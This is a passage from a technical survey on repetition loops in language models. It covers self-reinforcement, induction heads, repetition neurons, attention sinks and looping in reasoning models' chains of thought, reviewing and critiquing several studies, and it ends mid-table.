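Researchers could test the objective account by training models on their own output and checking whether the models loop less. He et al. found that ScratchGAN, a model trained this way, continued its own text slightly better than human text. This suggests that such training can remove exposure bias, but they did not measure whether it reduced loops.

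Riley and Chiang varied how much the input revealed about the output while keeping the training objective and the target text the same. They trained translation models on German or Chinese sentences from TED talks, cut to between 0 and 100 percent of their length, always with the full English translation as the target. Translations of complete sentences contained about as much repetition as human translations, and repetition increased as the input got shorter. For example, the model translated a sentence about the life expectancy of a child born in New Delhi almost perfectly when given all of it, but wrote "A child" eight times in a row when given only the first tenth.

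The objective and the repetition in the English text stayed the same, so neither can explain this difference. It also does not seem to arise because less informative input spreads the probabilities over more possible outputs, since repetition hardly changed when Riley and Chiang spread them with label smoothing instead. Random samples repeated no more than human translations at any input length, so the missing information led to loops only when the decoder searched for probable text.

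## How repetition reinforces itself inside a transformer

A model may start to repeat itself for several reasons, but it can keep repeating because it gives a sentence a higher probability each time the sentence recurs. This effect, called self-reinforcement, appears even in a model trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which a sentence repeats the one before it only about 0.02 percent of the time.

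### Each copy makes the next more likely

For *Learning to Break the Loop*, Jin Xu and colleagues trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103. In one text about the Moon, generated with greedy decoding, the model kept repeating "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands." To study such loops under controlled conditions, the researchers took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and repeated each one 100 times. They then fed these sequences to the model and recorded the probability it gave to every token.

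They used three measures. If the sentence has $L$ tokens and $x_{n,l}$ is token $l$ of the $n$-th repeat, the average token probability is

$$\text{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p(x_{n,l} \mid \text{all earlier tokens}),$$

where $n = 0$ is the original sentence. IP is the share of tokens that are more probable than they were in the original. The winner rate, WR, is the share that are more probable and are also the model's top choice, so that greedy decoding would pick them. Suppose the probabilities for "I love oranges ." are as follows:

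| Token | Original | First repeat | Top choice in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 0.20 | No |
| love | 0.10 | 0.70 | Yes |
| oranges | 0.01 | 0.60 | Yes |
| . | 0.30 | 0.90 | Yes |

The average token probability (TP) rises from 0.115 to 0.60. Every token becomes more probable (IP is 100 percent), and 75 percent of the tokens are now the model's top choice (WR). Greedy decoding would still not produce this repeat, because it would choose another word instead of "I". It loops only when every token in the span is the top choice.

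In the experiment, IP was above 90 percent after a single repeat for all three kinds of text. All three measures kept rising with further repeats and then leveled off. The random strings are the most informative case because only an earlier copy can make them predictable, while an ordinary sentence might become more predictable simply because the model has more context the second time. In one random string, which began "fría backed rounds Manganiello", the probability of "rounds" rose with each repeat.

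Sentences that started out more probable reinforced themselves faster, and their probability came close to a high ceiling after a few repeats. Greedy decoding and beam search select this kind of sentence. Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling helps because its sentences start out less probable and because a random choice can interrupt a copy before the reinforcement builds up.

These results are hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' Markov chain, in which the hundredth copy is no more probable than the second. But because the researchers supplied the copies, the experiment measures only how strongly a model tends to continue a loop, not how often it would enter one. They later used the same kind of artificial repetition in DITTO, a method for training models against looping.

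*FOCUS & RePAIR* repeated the test with the sentence about the peaceful cemetery. The token probabilities quickly rose until the next copy was nearly certain.

### Why loops are hard to leave

Small differences in token probability compound into large differences in the probability of repeating a whole span. If a span has ten tokens, each with probability $p$, the model completes another copy with probability $p^{10}$. If $p$ stays the same, the average number of further complete copies is $p^{10}/(1-p^{10})$.

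| Probability of each token | Chance of completing the next copy | Average number of further copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 9.5 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 99 |

The calculation assumes plain sampling, which leaves every token available. Truncation can remove the tokens that would end the loop. Once the leading token has a probability of 0.99, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only that token, and so does min-p at 0.1. A setting that makes loops rare in ordinary text can therefore make them permanent once they are established.

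One unexpected token may not be enough to escape a loop, because the earlier copies are still in the context and the model can start repeating them again. This may be why some outputs fell back into a loop after the Word Salad Chopper cut them short.

### Induction heads

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to every token's hidden state in two steps. First, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Then a feed-forward network, made up of units called neurons, processes each token separately. Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, has 32 layers, 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 neurons.

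Induction heads are the attention heads most closely linked to copying. When a text contains "A B … A", they make B more likely to come next. For the text "I love oranges . I love", the steps are:

1. In an early layer, a different head, called a previous-token head, adds information about "love" to the hidden state of "oranges". That hidden state now records which token came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "love", with these records. The match is at "oranges", so "oranges" gets most of the head's attention.
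3. The head copies information about "oranges" to the current position, which raises the logit of "oranges" as the next token.

*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) calls the last two steps matching and copying. Neither depends on what the words mean, which fits the finding that repetition also reinforces itself in random strings.

The way attention works also suggests why the effect grows and then levels off. Imagine an idealized induction head that gives a matching position 50 times as much weight as any other. The text has an opening of 100 tokens, followed by $n$ copies of a ten-token sentence. Each copy contains one match and nine other tokens, so the share of attention that goes to matches is

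$$a_n = \frac{50n}{50n + 9n + 100}.$$

| Copies | Attention on matches | Attention on the opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 63% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% |
| 10 | 72% | 14% |
| 100 | 83% | 2% |

The share of attention on matches approaches 85 percent but never passes it. Real models combine many heads, and a head's attention can also depend on distance, so this explains only the general shape of the curve. Still, it shows how a loop can draw attention away from the text before it. *Circular Reasoning* reports a related pattern in reasoning models, where attention concentrates on the first tokens and the most recent ones, which in a loop are all copies.

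*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) extends this idea with a mathematical analysis of what happens as the context grows. In the limit, the output of stacked attention layers depends only on the current token, so generation behaves like a Markov chain that is drawn into cycles. This better justifies Fu and colleagues' simple chain as a description of very long contexts, though not of language in general. The analysis does not establish how soon a real model gets near that limit.

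Induction heads form abruptly, early in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compared a model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after this change. When a word appeared again but was followed by something different than before, the later model was worse at predicting what followed. The model therefore tends to predict repeats even in ordinary text, before any loop begins.

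Aoyama and colleagues found that repeated word pairs within passages help these heads form. However, training on the same passages many times can damage them. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes a very small model that was trained with 50 percent repetition. Its matching score fell sharply, and it could no longer copy paragraphs at all.

Other parts of a model work against copying. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studied neurons in the last layer that adjust how spread out the next-token probabilities are. When a sequence repeated, the researchers held one such neuron at its average activity from the first occurrence. The entropy of the probabilities fell by up to 70 percent, which means the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming too certain of a repeat.

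Copying can also happen at the level of meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. With the token-level heads disabled, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. If the same happens in loops, disabling those heads could turn a verbatim loop into one that repeats the same point in new words, which most loop detectors would miss.

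### Repetition neurons

Attention heads are only part of the machinery. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a loop begins. They studied three English models and one Japanese model, each with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, and collected 1,000 looping texts from each. For every neuron $n$ they calculated

$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n - a_n,$$

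where $a_n$ is its average activation over the 30 tokens before the second copy starts and $\bar{a}_n$ is the average over the next 30. Only a few neurons had a large difference. They were most common in the last layer, with a smaller peak in the middle layers, and the strongest ones in Gemma-2B became more active as the loop went on.

A neuron that responds to loops may not cause them, so the researchers took 100 new looping texts per model and set the repetition neurons to zero from the start of the second copy. This reduced the number of texts that looped by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent with the best settings, and was more effective than zeroing random neurons. Perplexity changed little. Because the intervention began at the second copy, the experiment tested whether it could prevent a loop but did not test whether it could break an established one.

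The researchers also ran the opposite test, adding 1.0 to the activation of these neurons in texts that did not loop, and many of the texts began to loop. Activating random neurons had a weaker effect but also made many texts loop, which suggests that disturbing a model in almost any way can cause repetition.

One text about kitchen sinks gives better evidence that the repetition neurons promote copying. After the researchers activated these neurons, Gemma-2B finished its sentence normally and then began to repeat sentences from before the intervention. If the neurons merely favored words that are easy to repeat, the loop would probably have started immediately.

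Hiraoka and Inui estimate that repetition neurons account for roughly 30 percent of the repetition problem. Such a figure is hard to interpret when several parts of a model can do the same job, because disabling one may have little effect if another takes over. They also found that repetition neurons and induction heads tend to be in different layers in two of the three English models, so the two groups may have separate roles.

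### What it costs to disable copying

Copying is also useful because a model relies partly on recognizing repeated patterns to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. A fix for loops that disables copying could therefore make the model less capable.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, measured this trade-off, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. To find induction heads, they repeated random 50-token sequences four times and selected the 31 heads (3 percent of the total) that matched earlier copies most strongly. They then gave the model ten labeled examples, such as "Y K Y K: Foo" for a pattern and "I Y P X: Bar" for a random string, and asked it to label a new string. The table shows how disabling different parts of the model affected loops, the share of patterns the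 model recognized across five such tasks, and translation into English.

| Disabled part | Loops | Patterns recognized, change in percentage points | Translation, change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3% of induction heads | Sharp drop | −53 to −77 | – |
| Repetition neurons, last layers | Up to 40% fewer | −38 to −68 | −12.0 to −3.6 |
| Repetition neurons, middle layers | Fewer | −2 to −7 | −0.8 to +0.2 |

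Disabling the repetition neurons in the middle layers gave by far the best trade-off. It reduced loops with little harm, while the other two interventions nearly destroyed the model's ability to recognize patterns. The researchers also say that the middle-layer intervention reduces repetition in translation, but the share of distinct word pairs in the translations fell slightly. These results show only that the intervention does almost no harm to translation.

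The effect of induction heads on loops is less clear. Disabling random heads also reduced loops somewhat, and disabling more than the top 3 percent of induction heads made loops more common again. Looping therefore does not simply increase with the number of active induction heads.

Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which produce the copy. Their main evidence is that disabling both groups reduced pattern recognition by more than 90 percent in three of the five tasks, a larger reduction than disabling either group alone caused. This evidence doesn't show whether the two groups work in sequence or in parallel. If the heads acted only through the neurons, disabling the neurons would cause no further reduction once the heads were completely disabled. The larger combined reduction could mean that each group also contributes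 on its own, or that the researchers had disabled only part of each group.

### Repetition features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what it does. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to solve this problem by rewriting a model's internal numbers $x$ as a sum of features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps most of the $f_i(x)$ at zero for any given token, so that each feature tends to stand for one recognizable thing, such as a topic. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature by increasing or reducing the amount of $d_i$ in the model's hidden state.

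In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for features that cause repetition in three models. To choose which layers to search, they gave each model texts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer favored another "Jack" over "Jackson". Middle and final layers contributed most. They then strengthened the features in those layers one at a time and called a feature a repetition feature if the output's repetition score reached 0.4. For one layer of each model, the table shows the average repetition score on questions that ask for lists.

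| Model | Unchanged | Other features strengthened | Repetition features strengthened | Repetition features weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The increases are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers selected repetition features that raised the score when strengthened and drew the comparison group from features that did not raise it enough. The last column is better evidence because they did not select features by the effect of weakening them. Weakening the features made little difference on everyday factual questions, where there was less repetition to remove.

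The score is based on how often single words recur, including ordinary repeats of "the", so a lower score does not necessarily mean fewer loops.

It is unclear what the features represent. Those that appeared for more than one set of questions involved names, times and mathematics. Strengthening a feature for names might raise the score only because it makes the model write more names, even if the feature plays no role in copying.

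Yao and colleagues conclude that weakening the features does not harm the models. But on the list questions, perplexity was higher than with greedy decoding for Gemma (17.2 compared with 8.5) and GPT-2 (23.1 compared with 8.7), and lower for Llama (10.4 compared with 16.7). Looping text has low perplexity, so a rise could reflect either fewer loops or worse writing. As a practical remedy, the method had little advantage over ordinary top-k sampling for Gemma (0.13 compared with 0.14, where lower is better) or GPT-2 (0.13 for both). It helped Llama more (0.13 compared with 0.19).

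### When copying drowns out the rest

Another explanation focuses on the balance between induction heads and all other heads. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, define a toxicity ratio from the sizes of their contributions to the logits:

$$\tau = \frac{\lVert \ell_{\text{ind}} \rVert}{\lVert \ell_{\text{ind}} \rVert + \lVert \ell_{\text{other}} \rVert}$$

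A model's state counts as toxic when the ratio $\tau$ is at least 0.65. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, $\tau$ rose sharply during a task with a target of 512 repetitions and stayed fairly low on standard test questions. Entropy fell much faster in the toxic state.

This is consistent with induction heads sustaining loops, but the test is a poor model of an accidental loop because a task that requires repetition would use the copying heads even if they played no part in unwanted loops. The mathematical argument is also weak because it assumes that entropy is at its maximum just before the collapse, with every token in the vocabulary equally likely. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the maximum would be about 12 nats, but the paper's measurements start at about 5.

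The proposed remedy divides the output of the induction heads by $\log(t+2)$ after $t$ generated tokens. With natural logarithms, this leaves about 22 percent of the output after 100 tokens and 14 percent after 1,000, whether or not the text is repetitive. Perplexity rose only slightly, from 2.21 to 2.25, but the model could perform worse on any task that depends on copying late in a long text.

The paper's results also conflict. According to the text, the model followed repetition counts accurately up to 512, but a table gives a result of 118.9 for a target of 512. Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025. The idea that copying can dominate a model's predictions is plausible and fits the rest of the research, but this paper adds little reliable support.

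### One mechanism or several

Loops that look alike can involve different internal activity, although most of this research assumes they have the same cause. Mahaut and Franzon found this by producing the same loops in Pythia-1.4B from two kinds of prompt. They first gave the model 16,000 ordinary sentence openings, 82 percent of which led to loops. For each loop, the natural prompt was the opening plus anything the model wrote before the loop began. The second prompt contained only the looping span, written twice.

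The model's predictions were confident from the first copy with natural prompts, but became confident only around the second repeat with copied prompts. After several repeats, the model predicted both kinds of loop with high probability and low entropy.

The researchers estimated how strongly each attention head favored the next token of the loop over the most likely token that would break it. Two heads supported both kinds of loop, though in natural loops they did not reach full strength until the second repeat. A third head strongly supported only natural loops, and a fourth only copied ones. Most heads contributed a little to natural loops, and none worked strongly against them. In copied loops, most heads were close to neutral, and some increasingly favored breaking the loop.

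The two kinds of loop also responded differently to top-p sampling. One copied prompt repeated a line offering a free download of *Mortal Kombat: Legacy*, and the model continued that exact loop at $p$ = 0.2, 0.6 and 1. With the matching natural prompt, it repeated a line about a different film at 0.2 and did not loop at 1. More generally, the model often kept repeating with natural prompts but changed what it repeated, while it usually kept the same words when a copied prompt contained several copies. The test counted even a single repeat as repetition, so it gives little evidence of how often long loops survived.

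Mahaut and Franzon conclude that distinct mechanisms can sustain the same loop. But part of the contrast follows from the experimental design. Unlike a natural prompt, a copied prompt leaves out the text that first made the looping words probable, so confidence should be lower at the start of a copied loop even if the copying mechanism were the same.

A simpler reading is that the surrounding text can make some words in a loop probable, and induction heads can then raise their probability further once there are copies to match. This sequence fits the delayed activation of the shared heads in natural loops and the finding by Xu and colleagues that initially probable sentences reinforce themselves fastest. But it does not fully explain why some heads counteract copied loops and none counteract natural ones.

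The evidence on individual heads comes mainly from one model. In Pythia-70M, the two kinds of loop were much more alike, and both relied heavily on the same two heads. The 6.9-billion-parameter version gave broadly similar results to the 1.4-billion one, but the researchers had to run it at reduced numerical precision, so the comparison is less certain.

### When a model cannot keep repeating

Several models drift into unrelated text when asked to repeat one word many times, although self-reinforcement suggests they should have no trouble doing so. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to how models process the first token of a text.

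Attention weights have to add up to one, even when a head has nothing useful to attend to. Models learn to put much of the spare attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks this token, and a neuron in a later layer then adds very large values to the token's hidden state. Those values cause heads in the layers above to attend to the token.

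A long run of one word disrupts this process. Suppose a text consists of a fixed opening followed by $n$ copies of the same token. As $n$ grows, the opening's share of attention shrinks toward zero, as in the idealized head above. Yona and colleagues proved that the model's representation of the last token then approaches the one it would have if that token were the entire text. In practice, the first layer marks each copy as if it were the first token, so the copies attract far too much attention and the output departs from the task.

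Interventions support this explanation. When the researchers switched off the neurons responsible, the unusually large values fell for both the first token and the repeated ones. A targeted correction largely fixed the failure without reducing performance on other tasks. The researchers also found similar patterns in other Llama models and in Mistral.

A repeated sentence should be less likely to cause this error, because the first layer combines several different tokens into a result that does not resemble any one of them alone. Single-word loops can still last a long time, as the thousand copies of "are" show. The proof is about endless repetition, so it does not predict how many copies a particular model can produce before it fails.

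## Loops in the chains of thought of reasoning models

Loops became less common as models grew and instruction data improved, but they returned with reasoning models. A chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens, compared with 200 in many of the GPT-2 studies, so a loop has far more chances to start. Reasoning models also learn to return to earlier text, because their training examples restate the problem, check earlier steps and go back to try something else.

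Pipis and colleagues compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones on competition mathematics, using greedy decoding. Phi-4 rarely looped, while its reasoning version, Phi-4-reasoning, looped in 43 percent of responses. Some instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also looped, but the corresponding reasoning models looped more.

### How often reasoning models loop

The researchers gave nine reasoning models the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. Several of these models were distilled, meaning that a smaller model (the student) learned from text that a larger one (the teacher) wrote. QwQ-32B is the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models. The table shows some of the results for greedy decoding.

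| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Hard problems generally led to more loops. The researchers ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of responses to the hard problems and 13 percent of responses to the easy ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text," probably more often on easy problems because they solved more of them.

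Pipis and colleagues conclude that a key cause of looping is errors in learning, meaning differences between the student's probabilities and those in its training data. They argue that a student that had learned perfectly from its teacher would loop no more than the teacher does. This is true almost by definition, since any difference between student and teacher counts as an error in learning. The argument does not explain why these errors lead to loops and not just to wrong answers. The study also compares only one teacher, QwQ-32B, with its two students.

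One experiment used the earlier letter-pairing problem, on which the student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, ended in a verbatim loop. The researchers cut the text just before that final loop and had the student and its teacher each continue it five times. The student looped every time, while the teacher never did and reached the correct answer in some of its continuations. The researchers also sampled 50 longer continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for ideas that would help solve the problem. GPT-5 found such an idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

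In *Mismatch Matters* (2026), a Qwen3-8B teacher that took over from a student 200 tokens after the repetition had begun continued the loop in 93 percent of cases with greedy decoding. The two experiments used different models, and the first covers a single problem, but the contrast between them fits the evidence on self-reinforcement. A better model may avoid starting a loop but still be unable to leave one already in its context.

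### When the useful step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues explain how errors in learning cause loops by considering a point where the training examples contain two kinds of step. One makes progress but is hard to learn, such as the right next step of a proof. The other is easy to learn and leads back to earlier text, such as restating the problem.

Suppose there are $n$ types of situation, all equally common, and each has its own correct next step. The training examples take the correct step with probability $1-p$ and the easy step with probability $p$. A model that cannot tell the situations apart has to use the same probabilities in all of them: $q_0$ for the easy step and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for the others. Training maximizes the average log-probability of the examples,

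$$p\log q_0 + \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i.$$

The maximum is where each probability equals the overall frequency of that step in the data:

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

If $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the correct step comes next in the examples 70 percent of the time. The model splits that 0.7 evenly over five options, giving each 0.14, which is less than the 0.3 for the easy step. Greedy decoding therefore takes the easy step, returns to the same point and takes it again. The loop requires at least three options, because with two, each would get 0.35 and exceed the easy step's 0.3.

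The researchers tested this on an artificial task in which a small transformer must find a path through a network. The start node leads to a central node with five branches, each four steps long, and the goal is at the end of one branch. Given the connections, the start and the goal, the model writes a walk from the start to the goal. At each node, the walks in the training data moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

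Most steps in this task are easy because there is only one way forward, but at the central node the model has to work out which branch leads to the goal. With greedy decoding, the trained model kept moving between the start and the center and reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of cases, whereas picking a branch at random would succeed in 20 percent. When the branches were only two steps long, the right branch was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared.

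### Why a higher temperature is only a partial fix

The table shows how raising the temperature affects an idealized model at the central node, where it assigns a probability of 0.3 to the jump back and 0.14 to each branch on every visit.

| Temperature | Chance of jumping back | Average number of jumps before taking a branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Never takes one |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 |
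| 1 | 30% | 0.4 |

The loop soon disappears, but at every temperature above zero, the model takes the right branch only a fifth of the time. The trained model behaved similarly, with an accuracy of about 20 percent at all the higher temperatures tested.

In a second version of the task, some training walks took a wrong branch and came back, as real chains of thought do. Accuracy at a temperature of 1 reached 72 percent, but the model's walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The OpenThinker3 models likewise rarely looped at higher temperatures, but their responses were still longer than their teacher's.

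Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap, but developers still rely on it. AlphaNeural's copy of the Qwen3.5 9B documentation recommends a temperature of 1 for general reasoning tasks and a penalty on tokens that have already appeared.

The figures for the artificial tasks come from a corrected version of the paper. In the original, from December 2025, some models had also learned from padding, the filler tokens that bring training texts to the same length. Retraining them changed some findings, including how much the models overestimate the probability of jumping back, but not the main conclusions. The error did not affect the AIME results.

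### Repeating the same mistake

A model can also loop while it appears to make progress. One AIME problem asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly derived that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must those in the even positions. It then left the last digit out of the even-position sum but still required the other three digits to add up to 18. This would make the last digit zero, which the problem does not allow. The model identified the contradiction, started again and made the same mistake about five more times.

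Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern by changing the training walks. Each new walk followed a random branch to its end and went back to the start if it had not found the goal. No step was hard to learn, because all five branches were equally likely. The trained model's probabilities were close to 20 percent each, but small errors tended to make the same branches more likely on every visit. With greedy decoding, the model took its most-visited branch about 12 times on average and found the goal in only 44 percent of cases. At higher temperatures, accuracy was about 99 percent.

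From one visit to the center to the next, the model's top choice stayed the same in 80 percent of cases and its second choice in 60 percent. The model could have repeated its top choice by copying the branch it had just taken, but copying alone does not explain the stable second choice, because greedy decoding never takes the second choice.

Errors in learning explain only part of the looping, because even a perfect learner could loop under greedy decoding. It would give all five branches exactly the same probability, and a fixed tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first branch on the list, would choose the same branch forever. The training walks are also part of the problem, because they ignored which branches they had already tried. When the researchers made the walks slightly favor untried branches, the greedy loops disappeared and accuracy rose to 100 percent. This suggests that training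 real models on examples that try something new after a failure could reduce looping.

A few looping examples in the training data can make any loop harder to leave. In another experiment, one in 1,000 training walks moved back and forth between the start and the center forever. The trained model's probability of jumping back then kept rising as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed about the same.

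So few examples are enough because an ordinary walk rarely repeats the same round many times. It goes from the start to the center and straight back with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so it does this six times in a row with a probability of about 0.00009, whereas a looping walk always does. After six rounds, the walk is therefore about 12 times as likely to be a looping example as an ordinary one, even though looping examples are only 0.1 percent of the data. A model that had learned the data perfectly would also predict that the loop continues. Text collections contain some passages that repeat many times, so self-reinforcement in real models may partly be a correct inference from their training data.

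### Loops in arithmetic and logic puzzles

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan and colleagues used their LoopBench test, a set of 700 problems designed to cause loops. Three of its seven problem types are long calculations, such as dividing 1 by 13,631 to 350 decimal places. The other four are logic and planning puzzles, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The instructions require the model to show every step.

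The researchers distinguish number loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. Number loops were common in all kinds of models, but statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had a statement loop on 37 percent of the problems, while the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B had none.

The number-loop rates may be too high. The paper counts a response as a number loop if its repeated digits fill more than 500 tokens, on the grounds that no problem requires more than 500 digits. But one of its sample problems requires the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros and would count as a loop if the model wrote one digit per token. The paper does not report how many problems have answers like this.

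The researchers also tested six commercial models, each with its reasoning mode on and off. The table shows the percentage of LoopBench problems on which each one looped.

| Model | Number loops, reasoning on | Statement loops, reasoning on | Number loops, reasoning off | Statement loops, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
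| DeepSeek | 11.0 | 1.3 | 7.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-Plus | 14.0 | 1.1 | 16.0 | 0.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 16.4 | 0.3 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 18.6 | 4.9 | 19.4 | 1.4 |

Duan and colleagues write that most commercial models other than Claude and Gemini had number loops on more than 15 percent of problems, but in their table this is true of only four of the eight remaining results. Statement loops were rare in all six models, though reasoning mode made them somewhat more common. On the 30 AIME problems from 2025, DeepSeek looped once with reasoning on, and none of the others looped. These are 2025 models, so the rates may not apply to their successors.

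### Circling before the loop

A loop changes the model's internal state abruptly. In the examples that Duan and colleagues plotted, entropy fell almost to zero as soon as the repetition began, and the hidden states for the same token in successive copies of the repeated text became nearly identical. Attention also concentrated on the first and latest tokens, a pattern the researchers call V-shaped.

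Before a statement loop begins, the model often repeats its ideas in different words. To show this, the researchers averaged the hidden states within each sentence and used the averages to sort the sentences into 200 groups. The text kept returning to the same few groups well before any sentence repeated word for word. In the letter-pairing example from Pipis and colleagues, the model also rephrases its ideas before it repeats sentences exactly.

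However, the groups do not necessarily correspond to ideas. One contains "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem", which share a tone but not an argument. The method may therefore detect hesitation as well as circular reasoning.

Words such as "But" and "Wait" were especially frequent just before statement loops and received an unusually large share of the model's attention. Duan and colleagues conclude that this attention drives the loops. But the words may only be a sign that the reasoning is going badly, since a model that is stuck would use them more often whether or not they caused the loops. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites a study of Nemotron models in which "alternatively" was about four times as common in incorrect chains of thought as in correct ones.

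Duan and colleagues use these signs to predict statement loops. A classifier gives each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$ based on its hidden states, and a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up the scores:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in text that does not loop. The system raises an alarm when $S_i$ stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Suppose $r$ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and the alarm requires two sentences in a row. For scores of 0.9, 0.1, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1, $S_i$ is 0.4, 0, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.8. The last two values set off the alarm. The high first score has no lasting effect because the low second score brings $S_i$ back to 0.

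Across eight models, the method predicted 64 to 76 percent of loops, an average of 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal responses. All the tests used LoopBench problems, so it is unclear how well the method works on other tasks.

An early warning allows intervention before the loop starts. The researchers tested this by inserting an instruction to conclude and give the answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished its chain of thought in 88 percent of cases when the instruction came at the early warning, and in 80 percent when it came after the loop had started. With 50 test cases, the difference is only four cases, and finishing doesn't mean that the answer was correct.

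### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less than smaller ones from the same family. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and size, although their results show a clearer pattern within each family. The table gives the percentage of LoopBench problems with each type of loop at two temperatures ($\tau$).

| Model | Number loops, τ = 0.1 | Statement loops, τ = 0.1 | Number loops, τ = 0.6 | Statement loops, τ = 0.6 |
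|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6 | 61.4 | 17.1 | 44.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30.4 | 45.1 | 19.1 | 37.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4 | 45.4 | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.3 | 10.3 | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.6 | 7.1 | 22.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.4 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 4.3 |

In both the R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 families, the smallest model had the most statement loops. Number loops fell somewhat with size among the R1-Distill-Qwen models but rose steadily among the Qwen3 models. Adding the two types of loop together hides these trends. So does comparing models across families, because the largest R1-Distill-Qwen model had far more statement loops than the smallest Qwen3 model.

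The two studies also differ in three ways that could affect the results:

- **Tasks.** AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so long runs of digits are rarely needed. LoopBench often asks for hundreds of digits. A larger model might follow such a request further and write more repeated digits as a result, though neither study tested this.
- **Detection.** Pipis and colleagues applied their strict 30-token rule to all text, while Duan and colleagues used separate rules for digits and sentences.
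- **Decoding.** Pipis and colleagues used greedy decoding without a repetition penalty for their main comparison. Duan and colleagues sampled from the open models and applied a mild penalty to repeated tokens. The penalty probably does little against number loops, because all ten digits soon receive it.

Duan and colleagues had too little data on the AIME problems themselves to settle the question. At a temperature of 0.1, the smallest of the three R1-Distill-Qwen models looped on five of the 30 problems, and the two larger models looped on three each.

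Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, provide further evidence for an effect of size. Among failed attempts at the 2025 AIME problems, they counted those in which the model repeatedly resumed from a point it had already found to be wrong.

| Model | Failed attempts that loop, greedy decoding | Failed attempts that loop, top-p sampling |
|---|---|---|
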